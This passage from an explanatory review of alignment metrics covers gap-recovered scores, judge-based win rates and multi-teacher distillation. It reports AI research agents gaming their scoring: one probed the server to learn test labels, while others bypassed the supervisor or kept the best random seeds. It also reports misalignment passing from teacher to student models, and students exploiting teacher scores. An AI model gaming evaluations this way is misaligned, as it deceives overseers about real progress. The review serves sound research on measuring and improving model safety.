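For a supervisor with 200 features, this is 0.95 if the student shares 10 of them and 0.55 if it shares 90. The training method is the same in both cases, so a comparison of two methods has to use the same pair of models for both.

The score can fall while the student improves. Suppose the error rates of supervisor, student and ceiling are 20, 8 and 4 per cent, so the student recovers 0.75 of the gap. Giving the supervisor more correct labels then lowers its error rate to 8 per cent and the student's to 6, while the ceiling stays at 4. The student now recovers only 0.50 of the gap, because the supervisor improved more than the student did. Dong and colleagues find such declines both in theory and in experiments.

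A second ratio compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the small set of correct labels that the supervisor learned from. It divides the directly trained model's error by the student's, so a value below 1 means that direct training worked better. In simulations, the student had lower error when the weak and strong models shared few features and the labelled set was moderate in size, but higher error once the set grew large enough. Gap recovered cannot show this, because the directly trained model is neither its floor nor its ceiling.

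### Scores above 1 and very small gaps

A score above 1 means that the student did better than the same model trained on correct labels (the ceiling run), which can happen even if the student is far from perfect. The ceiling run may have been badly tuned or unlucky, or the "correct" labels may contain errors, as human preference labels usually do.

Small gaps make such scores common. If the three accuracies have independent standard errors of $e$ points each, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

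$$\frac{e}{g}\sqrt{1 + p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

With $e = 1$ and a score of 0.75, this is 0.06 for a gap of 20 points and 0.32 for a gap of 4. When the gap is no larger than the errors, the approximation is no longer accurate and the ratio can take almost any value.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on human preferences about harmlessness, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one. On one dataset, the supervisor was right 87.97 per cent of the time, the ceiling model 88.05 per cent, and a student trained with Burns and colleagues' extra confidence term 89.20 per cent. The gap recovered is therefore 1.23 divided by 0.08, or 1,537.5 per cent. The test set had 1,222 pairs of responses, so the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was about one pair. If the supervisor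 had judged two more pairs correctly, it would have outperformed the ceiling model, and the score would have been about −1,270 per cent.

The student that scored 1,537.5 per cent did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different harmlessness dataset. Another method scored 4,200 per cent on the first dataset but fell 8.5 points below the supervisor on the second. Plain training on weak labels also gave five scores above 1 and three below 0 across 12 combinations of model family and training data. Le and colleagues warn about the ratio and also report gains in percentage points, which for the 1,537.5 per cent student is only 1.23.

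Researchers can also leave out tasks where the gap is too small. The research group EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models on 25 datasets and excluded four on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly. Excluding them is sensible, but an average over the remaining 21 covers only tasks on which the models differ.

### A perfect score as the ceiling

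Some studies don't use a ceiling model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents developed training methods that beat those of 28 human researchers, measures how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score is closed. A model that rises from 60 to 75 out of 100 has closed 15 of 40 points, or 0.375 of the gap. With a measured ceiling of 80, the same gain would give 0.75. The fraction closed is also the share of errors that training removed, since errors fell from 40 to 25 per 100 answers.

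A perfect score is the same for everyone, requires no second training run and rules out results above 1. But it may be out of reach. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90, and one that started at 60 appears to have closed only three quarters of the distance. Developers also can't tell from a low fraction whether the method was poor or the model lacked the ability, while a measured ceiling helps them separate the two. The small-gap problem returns on nearly solved benchmarks, where going from 98 to 99 closes half the distance, as does going from 20 to 60 on a harder one.

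Developers who target several failures at once have to combine the fractions. Suppose one method closes 0.6 of the distance on each of three benchmarks, while another closes 0.9 on two and nothing on the third. Both have an ordinary average of 0.6. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three fractions, is 0.6 for the first method and 0 for the second, because one zero makes the product zero. If the second method closed 0.05 on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be 0.34.

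This suits safety training, where a model that no longer flatters users but still deceives them should not count as two thirds fixed. It also gives developers a reason to work on the most neglected benchmark, because raising one fraction from 0.05 to 0.10 improves the geometric mean by the same factor as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90. However, noise in the worst result has a large effect on the overall score. Negative fractions need a separate rule, and if developers replace them with zero, a method that makes one failure much worse gets the same score as a method that leaves it unchanged.

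### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. The researchers chose this problem partly because gap recovered gives every attempt a score. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters and only pretraining.

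The study used three binary tasks: choosing the better of two chat responses, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. The agents worked only on the chat task. Its training data came from two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Its test data came from these and from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check whether a method also worked on unfamiliar material.

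Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result on the chat task recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with a separate workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction. They shared findings and code, and a remote server scored the predictions they submitted by the gap recovered. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000, they reached 0.97. In a trial without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their result was still almost three times the human one.

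One of the simple methods, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true from false, gave more weight to examples where this direction agreed with the supervisor, and combined 16 trained copies of the student.

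The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent bypassed the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had written them. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best. Most directly, one agent changed its prediction for a single test example, resubmitted to the scoring server, and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and limits on submissions stopped them only when set as low as around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

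Wen and colleagues ran two follow-up tests of how well the honest methods carried over. They first applied two of the methods to the other tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to components. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. They then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has therefore not been tested on production infrastructure, and the failure of a different method is weak evidence of how it would perform there.

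### What 0.97 means

On this chat task and with these two models, a student trained without any correct labels did nearly as well as one trained only on correct labels. That is a large advance on the earlier methods. The score of 0.97 is the fraction of the gap between floor and ceiling that the student closed, not its accuracy. With a floor of 60 per cent, the student would be right 69.7 per cent of the time if the ceiling were 70 per cent, and 89.1 per cent of the time if it were 90 per cent.

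The score is probably somewhat too high even for its own task. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the agents could select whatever happened to score well on it. The results of 0.94 and 0.47 on the other tasks are better evidence that the best method is useful in general, and they show how much its score depends on the task.

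Relative scores are also hard to interpret when the student benefits from techniques, such as combining 16 copies of a model, that would presumably help a model trained on correct labels too. Suppose the floor is 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 79.4, for a relative score of 0.97. If the same techniques raised the ceiling to 82, the relative score would fall to 0.88. To measure only how much the flawed labels reduce performance, researchers would have to give the ceiling model every improvement the student receives.

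Comparing with 0.23 also exaggerates the difference between people and agents. The two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours to work.

The score of 0.97 is even weaker evidence about supervising superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues' two reservations apply to it, and some of the agents' methods relied heavily on what the student could already do unaided. Wen and colleagues say the second method failed on coding because it relied on the student's own predictions, which were much worse there. A supervisor may need the most help on tasks where the student's unaided judgement is least reliable.

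### Win rates against one opponent

Many alignment results have no correct labels at all, only a judge, often itself a language model, that picks the better of two answers. Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model with a single fixed opponent and rank the models by win rate. (Papers often call this opponent an anchor or baseline, but it plays no part in training.)

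The size of an improvement in win rate depends on the opponent, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. In the Bradley–Terry model, raising a model's quality by 0.5 units increases its win rate from 50 to 62 per cent against an opponent that was its equal, but only from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent against an opponent that was 3 units better. With 750 independent prompts for each version, the first difference is nearly five standard errors and the second just over two. Liu and colleagues' DPO experiments were like the second case, because the original Mistral model won only 7.6 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4.

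In the Bradley–Terry model, changing the opponent never changes the true order of the models. This does not always hold for real preferences. Suppose three models answer 100 coding questions, 100 medical questions and 100 requests for poems. The judge ranks them A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on medicine, and C, A, B on poems. A then beats B on coding and poems, B beats C on coding and medicine, and C beats A on medicine and poems. Each of these wins is by 200 to 100.

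| Opponent | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (itself) | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% (itself) | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% (itself) | B, C, A |

In this example, the choice of opponent determines which model wins. The judge has made no mistake, because its preferences are consistent on every question. The cycle comes only from adding up the results across questions. Because of this cycle, a single overall ranking of these models has no clear meaning.

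### How often judges are inconsistent

A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same question. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for both types of cycle with 20 models on AlpacaEval. To limit the effect of answer order, they showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4 per cent of questions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5 per cent when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23 per cent, whatever the models. Most of this came from a bias towards answers in a particular position, which affected at least one of the three comparisons on over 96 per cent of questions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on questions where answer order did not affect its choices. Asking the judge to reason step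 by step reduced the position bias but increased the number of cycles.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among whole models when they had each pair of answers judged in both orders, so the three-way example above illustrates a possible problem rather than one found in AlpacaEval. They did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50 per cent of the time against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. If the results were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent.

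Differences of this size can reorder models with similar scores. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, and only 20 per cent of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of positions. This test is strict, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved. It therefore shows that exact positions are unreliable, but not that weak models can rank among strong ones.

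Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into one score per model. They compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. After a correction for answer length, the tournament ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.863 with the human one, against 0.821 for AlpacaEval's fixed opponent. (A Kendall correlation is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair.) With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the tournament put about 13 in the wrong order and the fixed opponent about 17, a modest improvement for so many extra comparisons.

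Xu and colleagues also propose a shorter version in which a new model first meets one opponent and then others increasingly close to its own level, similar to a binary search. On a list of 20 models, the new model plays five matches instead of 19, and the rankings were almost as good as those of the full tournament.

### Why the best model is a poor opponent

Most benchmarks will probably keep using a single opponent because it requires fewer comparisons than testing every pair of models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested which model to use as the opponent. Using 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, they made each model the opponent in turn and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all possible pairs. With five judges, this took more than 850,000 comparisons.

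Rankings were most accurate when the opponent came from the middle of the field and least accurate when it came from either end. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the opponent gave a correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, which means about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Using o3, the strongest model, gave a correlation of 0.818, or about 21 wrong pairs. The ranking based on Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was almost as inaccurate.

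Comparing two models with the same opponent helps to rank them only if they get different verdicts. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts could do little to distinguish the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of comparisons with o3 were informative in this sense, compared with 61 per cent for o3 Mini, the highest share for any opponent.

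Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to reliably detect a small difference between two models, even with the most informative opponent. Suppose one model is better than another on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate them. Researchers need 617 such prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this advantage. Because only some prompts separate the models, they need about 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative opponent and 1,372 with o3. A 60 to 40 advantage requires only 251 to 341 prompts in total, depending on the opponent.

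The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. But agreement with people was low throughout. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, even the ranking from all pairs of models had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human one, and rankings based on several single opponents correlated better. Comparing all pairs removes the dependence on one opponent, but it cannot correct for a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

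Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly advise against using a shared opponent when the question can be answered without one. Someone who wants to know whether a new training method improves on an old one should compare those two models directly and draw no conclusions about others. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than measuring each model against an outside opponent. For a full leaderboard, they recommend choosing a mid-ranked opponent, checking on a small sample that it separates the models, and publishing the share of comparisons that were informative. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst choices of opponent.

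As models improve, a benchmark that keeps the same opponent for years will end up with a weak one relative to current models. Replacing the opponent lets the benchmark distinguish between new models again, but the new win rates are not comparable with the old ones unless someone also runs the older models against the new opponent.

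## Specialist models as the target for a general model

A specialist model can set the top of a relative scale. In several 2026 training recipes, the final model also learns to copy the specialist, so the same model is both the training target and the standard for judging the result.

Developers train specialists separately because different skills need different training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters that combines two experts trained from the same early checkpoint. The agentic expert learned coding, mathematics, science and search in a very large reinforcement learning run, mostly on tasks that a program or detailed rubric can score. The alignment expert learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. These are harder to score, so Beam's developers kept the runs short and had people check the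 model's behaviour regularly. Solar Open 2, an open Korean model with 250 billion parameters, draws on twelve specialists. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes each as strongest in its own domain but too unbalanced to release alone.

The simplest way to combine specialists is to fine-tune a student on answers they write. But the student is then trained only to continue a teacher's text, so once it makes a mistake, it is in a situation its training never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher correct answers that the student writes.

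### How the teachers correct the student

With several teachers, each round of training has four steps:

1. A routing rule assigns the prompt to one teacher, for example a coding problem to the coding specialist.
2. The student writes a response.
3. The teacher reads the response without writing anything itself. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next.
4. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's at the same positions and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer.

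For a prompt $x$ with teacher $k(x)$ and a response of $T$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{k(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose a student has written "This rash is" and gives "definitely" a probability of 0.8 and "probably" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence at this position is 0.53 nats. If the student shifts to 0.4 and 0.6, it drops to 0.02.

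In RLHF, developers weigh the reward against a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. When a student is trained to match a specialist teacher, the divergence is the whole objective, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. The reward still has an indirect effect, because maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy that is optimal under that penalised objective. If the specialist reached that optimum in its own training, a student that copies it is in effect training on the specialist's reward, with the same penalty strength and any errors in the reward.

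Upstage makes an informal version of this argument to explain why Solar Open 2 has no separate reward at this stage. Omitting the reward also saves computation, because the student has to generate only one response per prompt instead of a group to compare. Upstage knowingly gave up the chance that a reward would make the student better than its teachers.

### Alignment as one specialist's domain

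Four of Solar Open 2's twelve specialists cover preference and alignment, with one each for instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention. The other eight cover reasoning, agents and tools. Every training prompt has exactly one teacher, so the safety specialist does not directly influence how the student answers a coding prompt.

Beam's developers also sorted the training data into families and fixed each teacher's share in advance.

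| Training prompts | Agentic expert | Alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, code, terminal work, search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, reasoning-only data | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, mixed data | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, calibration, identity, safety | 0% | 100% |

The people who label the datasets decide which teacher the model learns from when a prompt involves both safety and agentic work. Reflection AI ranks safety as a principle that no instruction may override, but the routing table treats it as a category of prompts. If the model could pass an ordinary coding task by deleting a failing test, the agentic expert is its only teacher. Two precautions narrow this gap, though both depend on someone having foreseen the problem. The alignment expert teaches the agent tasks in the safety data, which include dangerous tool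 calls and malicious instructions hidden in documents. The agentic expert also got zero reward on office-type tasks when a judge model caught it taking shortcuts.

Where both experts teach, the program picks one at random for each response, and the student learns a compromise because it cannot see which one was picked. If teacher A handles a share $r$ of the responses, the best compromise at each position is proportional to $p_A^{\,r}\,p_B^{\,1-r}$, a weighted geometric mean. This gives more influence to the more certain teacher, whether or not its certainty is justified. Suppose an agent is about to overwrite a file. The agentic expert would stop to ask the user 1 per cent of the time, and the alignment expert would ask 90 per cent of the time. With an even split, the student would ask 23 per cent of the time, about half the ordinary average of 45.5. If the agentic expert asked only once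 in 10,000 cases, the student's figure would fall to 3 per cent.

After training, the model has to work out from the prompt alone which teacher's behaviour fits. Reflection AI tested for "split-braining", in which the student switches between its teachers' habits according to superficial cues. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. However, the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a new output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. The reverse test, whether the model keeps the alignment expert's caution in the middle of a long coding task, matters more for safety. The models' ingrained agentic habits are a mildly discouraging sign for that test.

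Beam's safety results show that a student can differ from its teacher even in an area where that teacher alone is responsible. Reinforcement learning raised the alignment expert's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 per cent in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless requests by 10.5 per cent. During distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4 per cent and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9 per cent. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, which implies rates of roughly 93 and 74 per cent for the expert. Judged against its teacher, Beam lost some of its safety training, but a user tired of needless refusals might well prefer the student. It is unclear from these figures whether the agentic expert caused the shift or the student learned incompletely from the alignment expert.

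### What a recovery rate leaves out

Upstage's main evaluation compares Solar Open 2 with rival models rather than with its twelve teachers, so it can't show how much of each specialist's skill survived. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Branch and Consolidate*. They trained six specialists from a company-internal version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, then combined the six and calculated how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the combined model recovered. The floor is the starting model's average score over the six domains. The ceiling is the average of the specialists' scores, each in its own domain, so no single model has reached it.

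The student recovered 97.0 per cent of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8 per cent for IM-MOPD, the strongest earlier method. In benchmark points, the student scored 73.57 and IM-MOPD 72.95, where 70.10 would mean recovering none of the gain and 73.67 all of it. In a second test, on a 4-billion-parameter model with public data, the lead was smaller, at 97.5 per cent to 94.1 per cent.

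The average also conceals an uneven result. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

| Domain | Starting model | Specialist | Final student | Gain recovered | Gain recovered, IM-MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 | 97% | 84% |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 | 155% | 91% |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 | 84% | 36% |
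| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 | 90% | 104% |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 | 92% | 58% |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 | 85% | 82% |

The student outscored the specialist on perception, which covers images and video, and this made up for shortfalls elsewhere. Excluding perception, the student recovered 90 per cent of the specialists' gains. Liang and colleagues reasonably report the aggregate because some specialists improved so little that individual ratios are noisy, and they also publish the separate scores. But an average can hide a decline in one area. Plain multi-teacher distillation recovered 30 per cent overall, even though its score on agentic business tasks fell from 72.90 at the start to 69.26.

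None of the six specialists covers safety, so the recovery rate would not have changed if the student had become more willing to help with harmful requests. Four of the six domains also rely on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect.

The distillation loss is an even less reliable measure of success. Liang and colleagues normally trained on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't. When they used random prompts instead, the student ended up closer to its teachers by that loss but recovered 13.9 percentage points less of their gain. The student and teachers probably already agreed on most of the random prompts, so the student had little to learn from those prompts.

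Part of the recipe brings back the anchor in another form. Before distillation, Liang and colleagues average the weights of the starting model and all six specialists. A frozen copy of this average then acts as a seventh teacher on prompts that the starting model could already answer, which keeps the student near its starting point. Without this teacher, the student kept drifting and its recovery fell from 91.3 to 60.8 per cent, both measured before a final stage of refinement. Recovery also fell, to 60.7 per cent, when the loss was averaged over all tokens instead of weighting all teachers equally, because teachers with long responses then dominated training.

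### Whether separate peaks are compatible

Using separate specialists as the ceiling for a general model assumes that one model could match them all. In principle, a large enough model can do this if the specialists' prompts never overlap, because it can behave like a different specialist on each kind of prompt. Yang, Fan and colleagues prove a small version of this in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) for a single linear layer, the basic building block of these networks. They show that one layer can reproduce two specialists exactly if their inputs have no directions in common, but can do no better than average their weights if the inputs are statistically identical.

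A student can't match both specialists on a prompt where their responses conflict. Suppose a helpfulness specialist answers 95 of 100 borderline medical requests, and a safety specialist refuses 90 of the same 100. If one benchmark counts answers and the other counts refusals, a student that answers half of the requests before training scores 50 on both. However many it answers after training, its two scores add up to 100. Its average therefore stays at 50, compared with 92.5 for the specialists, and its recovery is zero under any training method.

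Real safety benchmarks avoid this contradiction by expecting refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones. A model that could tell the two apart perfectly would get full marks on both, so some of the conflict comes from limited ability. In early experiments, Reflection AI found that enlarging the alignment expert from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7 per cent in relative terms. The success rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1 per cent, so the trade-off shrank but remained.

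Behaviour learned on one kind of prompt can also spread to others. Some of the alignment expert's training tasks required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, and it then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, so Reflection AI had to add penalties for this. Liang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used a short final stage to improve general reasoning. The general reasoning score rose from 96.9 to 99.6 per cent of the specialist's, but the domain reasoning score slipped from 100.2 to 98.9 per cent. It would have dropped to 96.6 per cent if they had not brought the domain specialist back as a teacher.

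### Students that beat their teachers

Reflection AI compares Beam with its experts on 15 benchmarks, and Beam beat the best expert score in the table on 11 of them. Many of the margins are small, such as 81.1 against 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The largest is on a simulated banking helpdesk, where Beam scored 35.1 and the alignment expert 26.0. That task needs both careful tool use and attention to a customer, but the table gives no score for the agentic expert, so Beam may not have beaten both experts.

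A student can outperform a teacher it is trained to copy because it also learns from the other teachers and from its own earlier training. Beam's student was first fine-tuned on both experts' data and on answers the experts had written.

How well a general model appears to match specialists depends heavily on the comparison. Yang and colleagues fused a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both based on the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, by solving equations for the weights instead of training. The fused model averaged 61.1 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the coding specialist. But each specialist's average includes benchmarks in the other's subject. Using only the relevant specialist's score on each benchmark gives an average of 62.8, and the fused model trailed that specialist on five of the seven. By this stricter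 standard, the fused model recovered about 94 per cent of the specialists' gain over the original base model, which is still impressive for a method with no training.

### Performance beyond the training prompts

Researchers usually measure recovery rates in the domains the teachers taught. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recovery outside those domains in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets of differing difficulty, distilled them back into the original model, and tested the students on easier and harder problems.

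When trained with one teacher at a time, the students reached 97.1 per cent of their specialist teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks, which resemble much of the training data. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from. The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those problems, so the students acquired most of that loss.

A better teacher did not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the specialists with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that is better at the hard problems too. Its students reached 99.3 per cent of its score on the easier benchmarks but scored 3.0 points below the starting model on the hard ones. The narrow range of training prompts appears to be a separate cause. When they mixed 10 per cent of broader mathematics problems into a set of school-level ones, the student outscored the starting model on all five benchmarks.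 On one competition set, it scored 100 per cent and its teacher scored 95.

The way Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks exaggerates part of this result. They counted a benchmark as outside the training range if at least one specialist scored 97 per cent or less of the starting model's score. The "outside" group therefore consists of tests on which at least one specialist got worse, so a decline in the specialists' students is expected. The losses under the larger teacher are better evidence because Wang and colleagues did not use that teacher's scores to sort the benchmarks.

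Skills that a student learned separately also did not combine reliably. One student learned coding from one teacher and work with long documents from another, and it improved on every test of the separate skills. But on questions about long stretches of code, it scored 44 per cent, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such pairings, students scored 18 to 24 per cent below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Reinforcement learning on the mixed data did no better on average, so the problem is not specific to distillation. All the students had 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may combine skills more easily.

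Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy much like the seventh teacher in *Branch and Consolidate*, using the starting model as the teacher on coding prompts and a specialist as the teacher for mathematics. Five of eight scores outside the training range improved, with the 2025 AIME score rising 6.7 points, and the score on school mathematics fell by only 0.2 points.

### Flaws that pass from teacher to student

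Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody meant to teach. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait. In one experiment, a student trained on number sequences written by a teacher that loved owls came to prefer owls too.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether this also happens when the student writes all the text. They made teachers by fine-tuning well-behaved models on harmful responses to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. The students started from the same well-behaved models. During training, the students responded to harmless prompts on many topics, and the teacher only scored the tokens the student wrote. The researchers mainly measured the share of later responses that were coherent but harmful, untruthful or unhelpful.

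For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this share was 6.7 per cent before training and 83.3 per cent for the teachers. On-policy distillation raised the students to 67.2 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' responses. If misalignment is measured like a skill, the distilled students closed 79 per cent of the gap between the original model and the teachers. They became just as misaligned when the researchers removed misaligned student responses before each update.

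The choice of prompts made a large difference. With mathematics problems, on-policy distillation raised the share to only 24.5 per cent, despite using about six times as many examples. A flaw in a mathematics specialist may therefore spread less if the general model learns only mathematics from it, but 24.5 per cent is still well above 6.7 per cent.

Distillation can also repair a misaligned model. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, every form of distillation they tried brought the students back close to their original behaviour. In a recipe with many teachers, a sound safety specialist might undo some of what a flawed coding specialist passes on. These experiments used one teacher at a time, so they don't show which teacher would have more influence.

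The teacher and student can come from different model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen fine-tuned smaller models on only the correct answers. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent has to choose between its business objective and avoiding a stated risk to people.

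| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on correct answers | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, fine-tuned on correct answers | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy distillation | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy distillation | 33.4% | 42.5% |

The percentages are the share of risky scenarios in which the student avoided the harm. On-policy distillation had a much smaller effect than fine-tuning here. For Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of distillation's effect came from the harm-accepting teacher, since a student with an unmodified Qwen3-32B teacher scored 35.5 per cent.

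Much of the difference between the students came from the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and the gap between the two Qwen students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. Later preference training made the students more careful but did not remove the difference between them.

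Transfer was weaker from teachers based on Mistral Small, and the Granite students trained on them barely differed. The Qwen teachers also had no consistent effect on students' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. This is little reassurance, because the teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests. A developer who screened specialists only by their refusals would have rated the harm-accepting teacher about as safe as the other.

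### When the teacher's scores mislead

A sound teacher can also produce a bad student. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that the teacher's log-probabilities themselves act as a reward, which the student receives on its own text, and that this text may look nothing like the teacher's. Their point challenges Upstage's argument that the student has nothing to exploit without a separate reward.

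In the clearest failure, Qwen3-4B was the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model that had only been pretrained. After training, 99.4 per cent of the student's answers to competition problems reached the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1 and 0 per cent for the teacher. The training curves did not reveal the problem, because the loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run. Accuracy also rose, from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent.

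Before training began, this teacher already gave its best scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. Once a passage has started to loop, the teacher gives each further repetition a high probability, though it would almost never start such a loop itself. The policy that learned to send empty messages under a KL budget exploited the same weakness, since it also used most of that budget to start a pattern.

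The successful run used a student that could already reason and a teacher trained from the same model with reinforcement learning. The teacher favoured correct, concise answers, and the student's accuracy rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, close to the teacher's 39.3. Distillation made correct answers much more frequent but did not extend what the student could do. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem and some checking by hand, Cui and colleagues found that the untrained student solved 73 competition problems and the trained one solved 65 of those 73 and no others.

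With the same teacher, fine-tuning the student first, as Beam's developers did, reduced the collapse because the student then wrote fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from training also reduced the collapse, and it raised average accuracy by 3.1 percentage points.

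## Human experts as the standard

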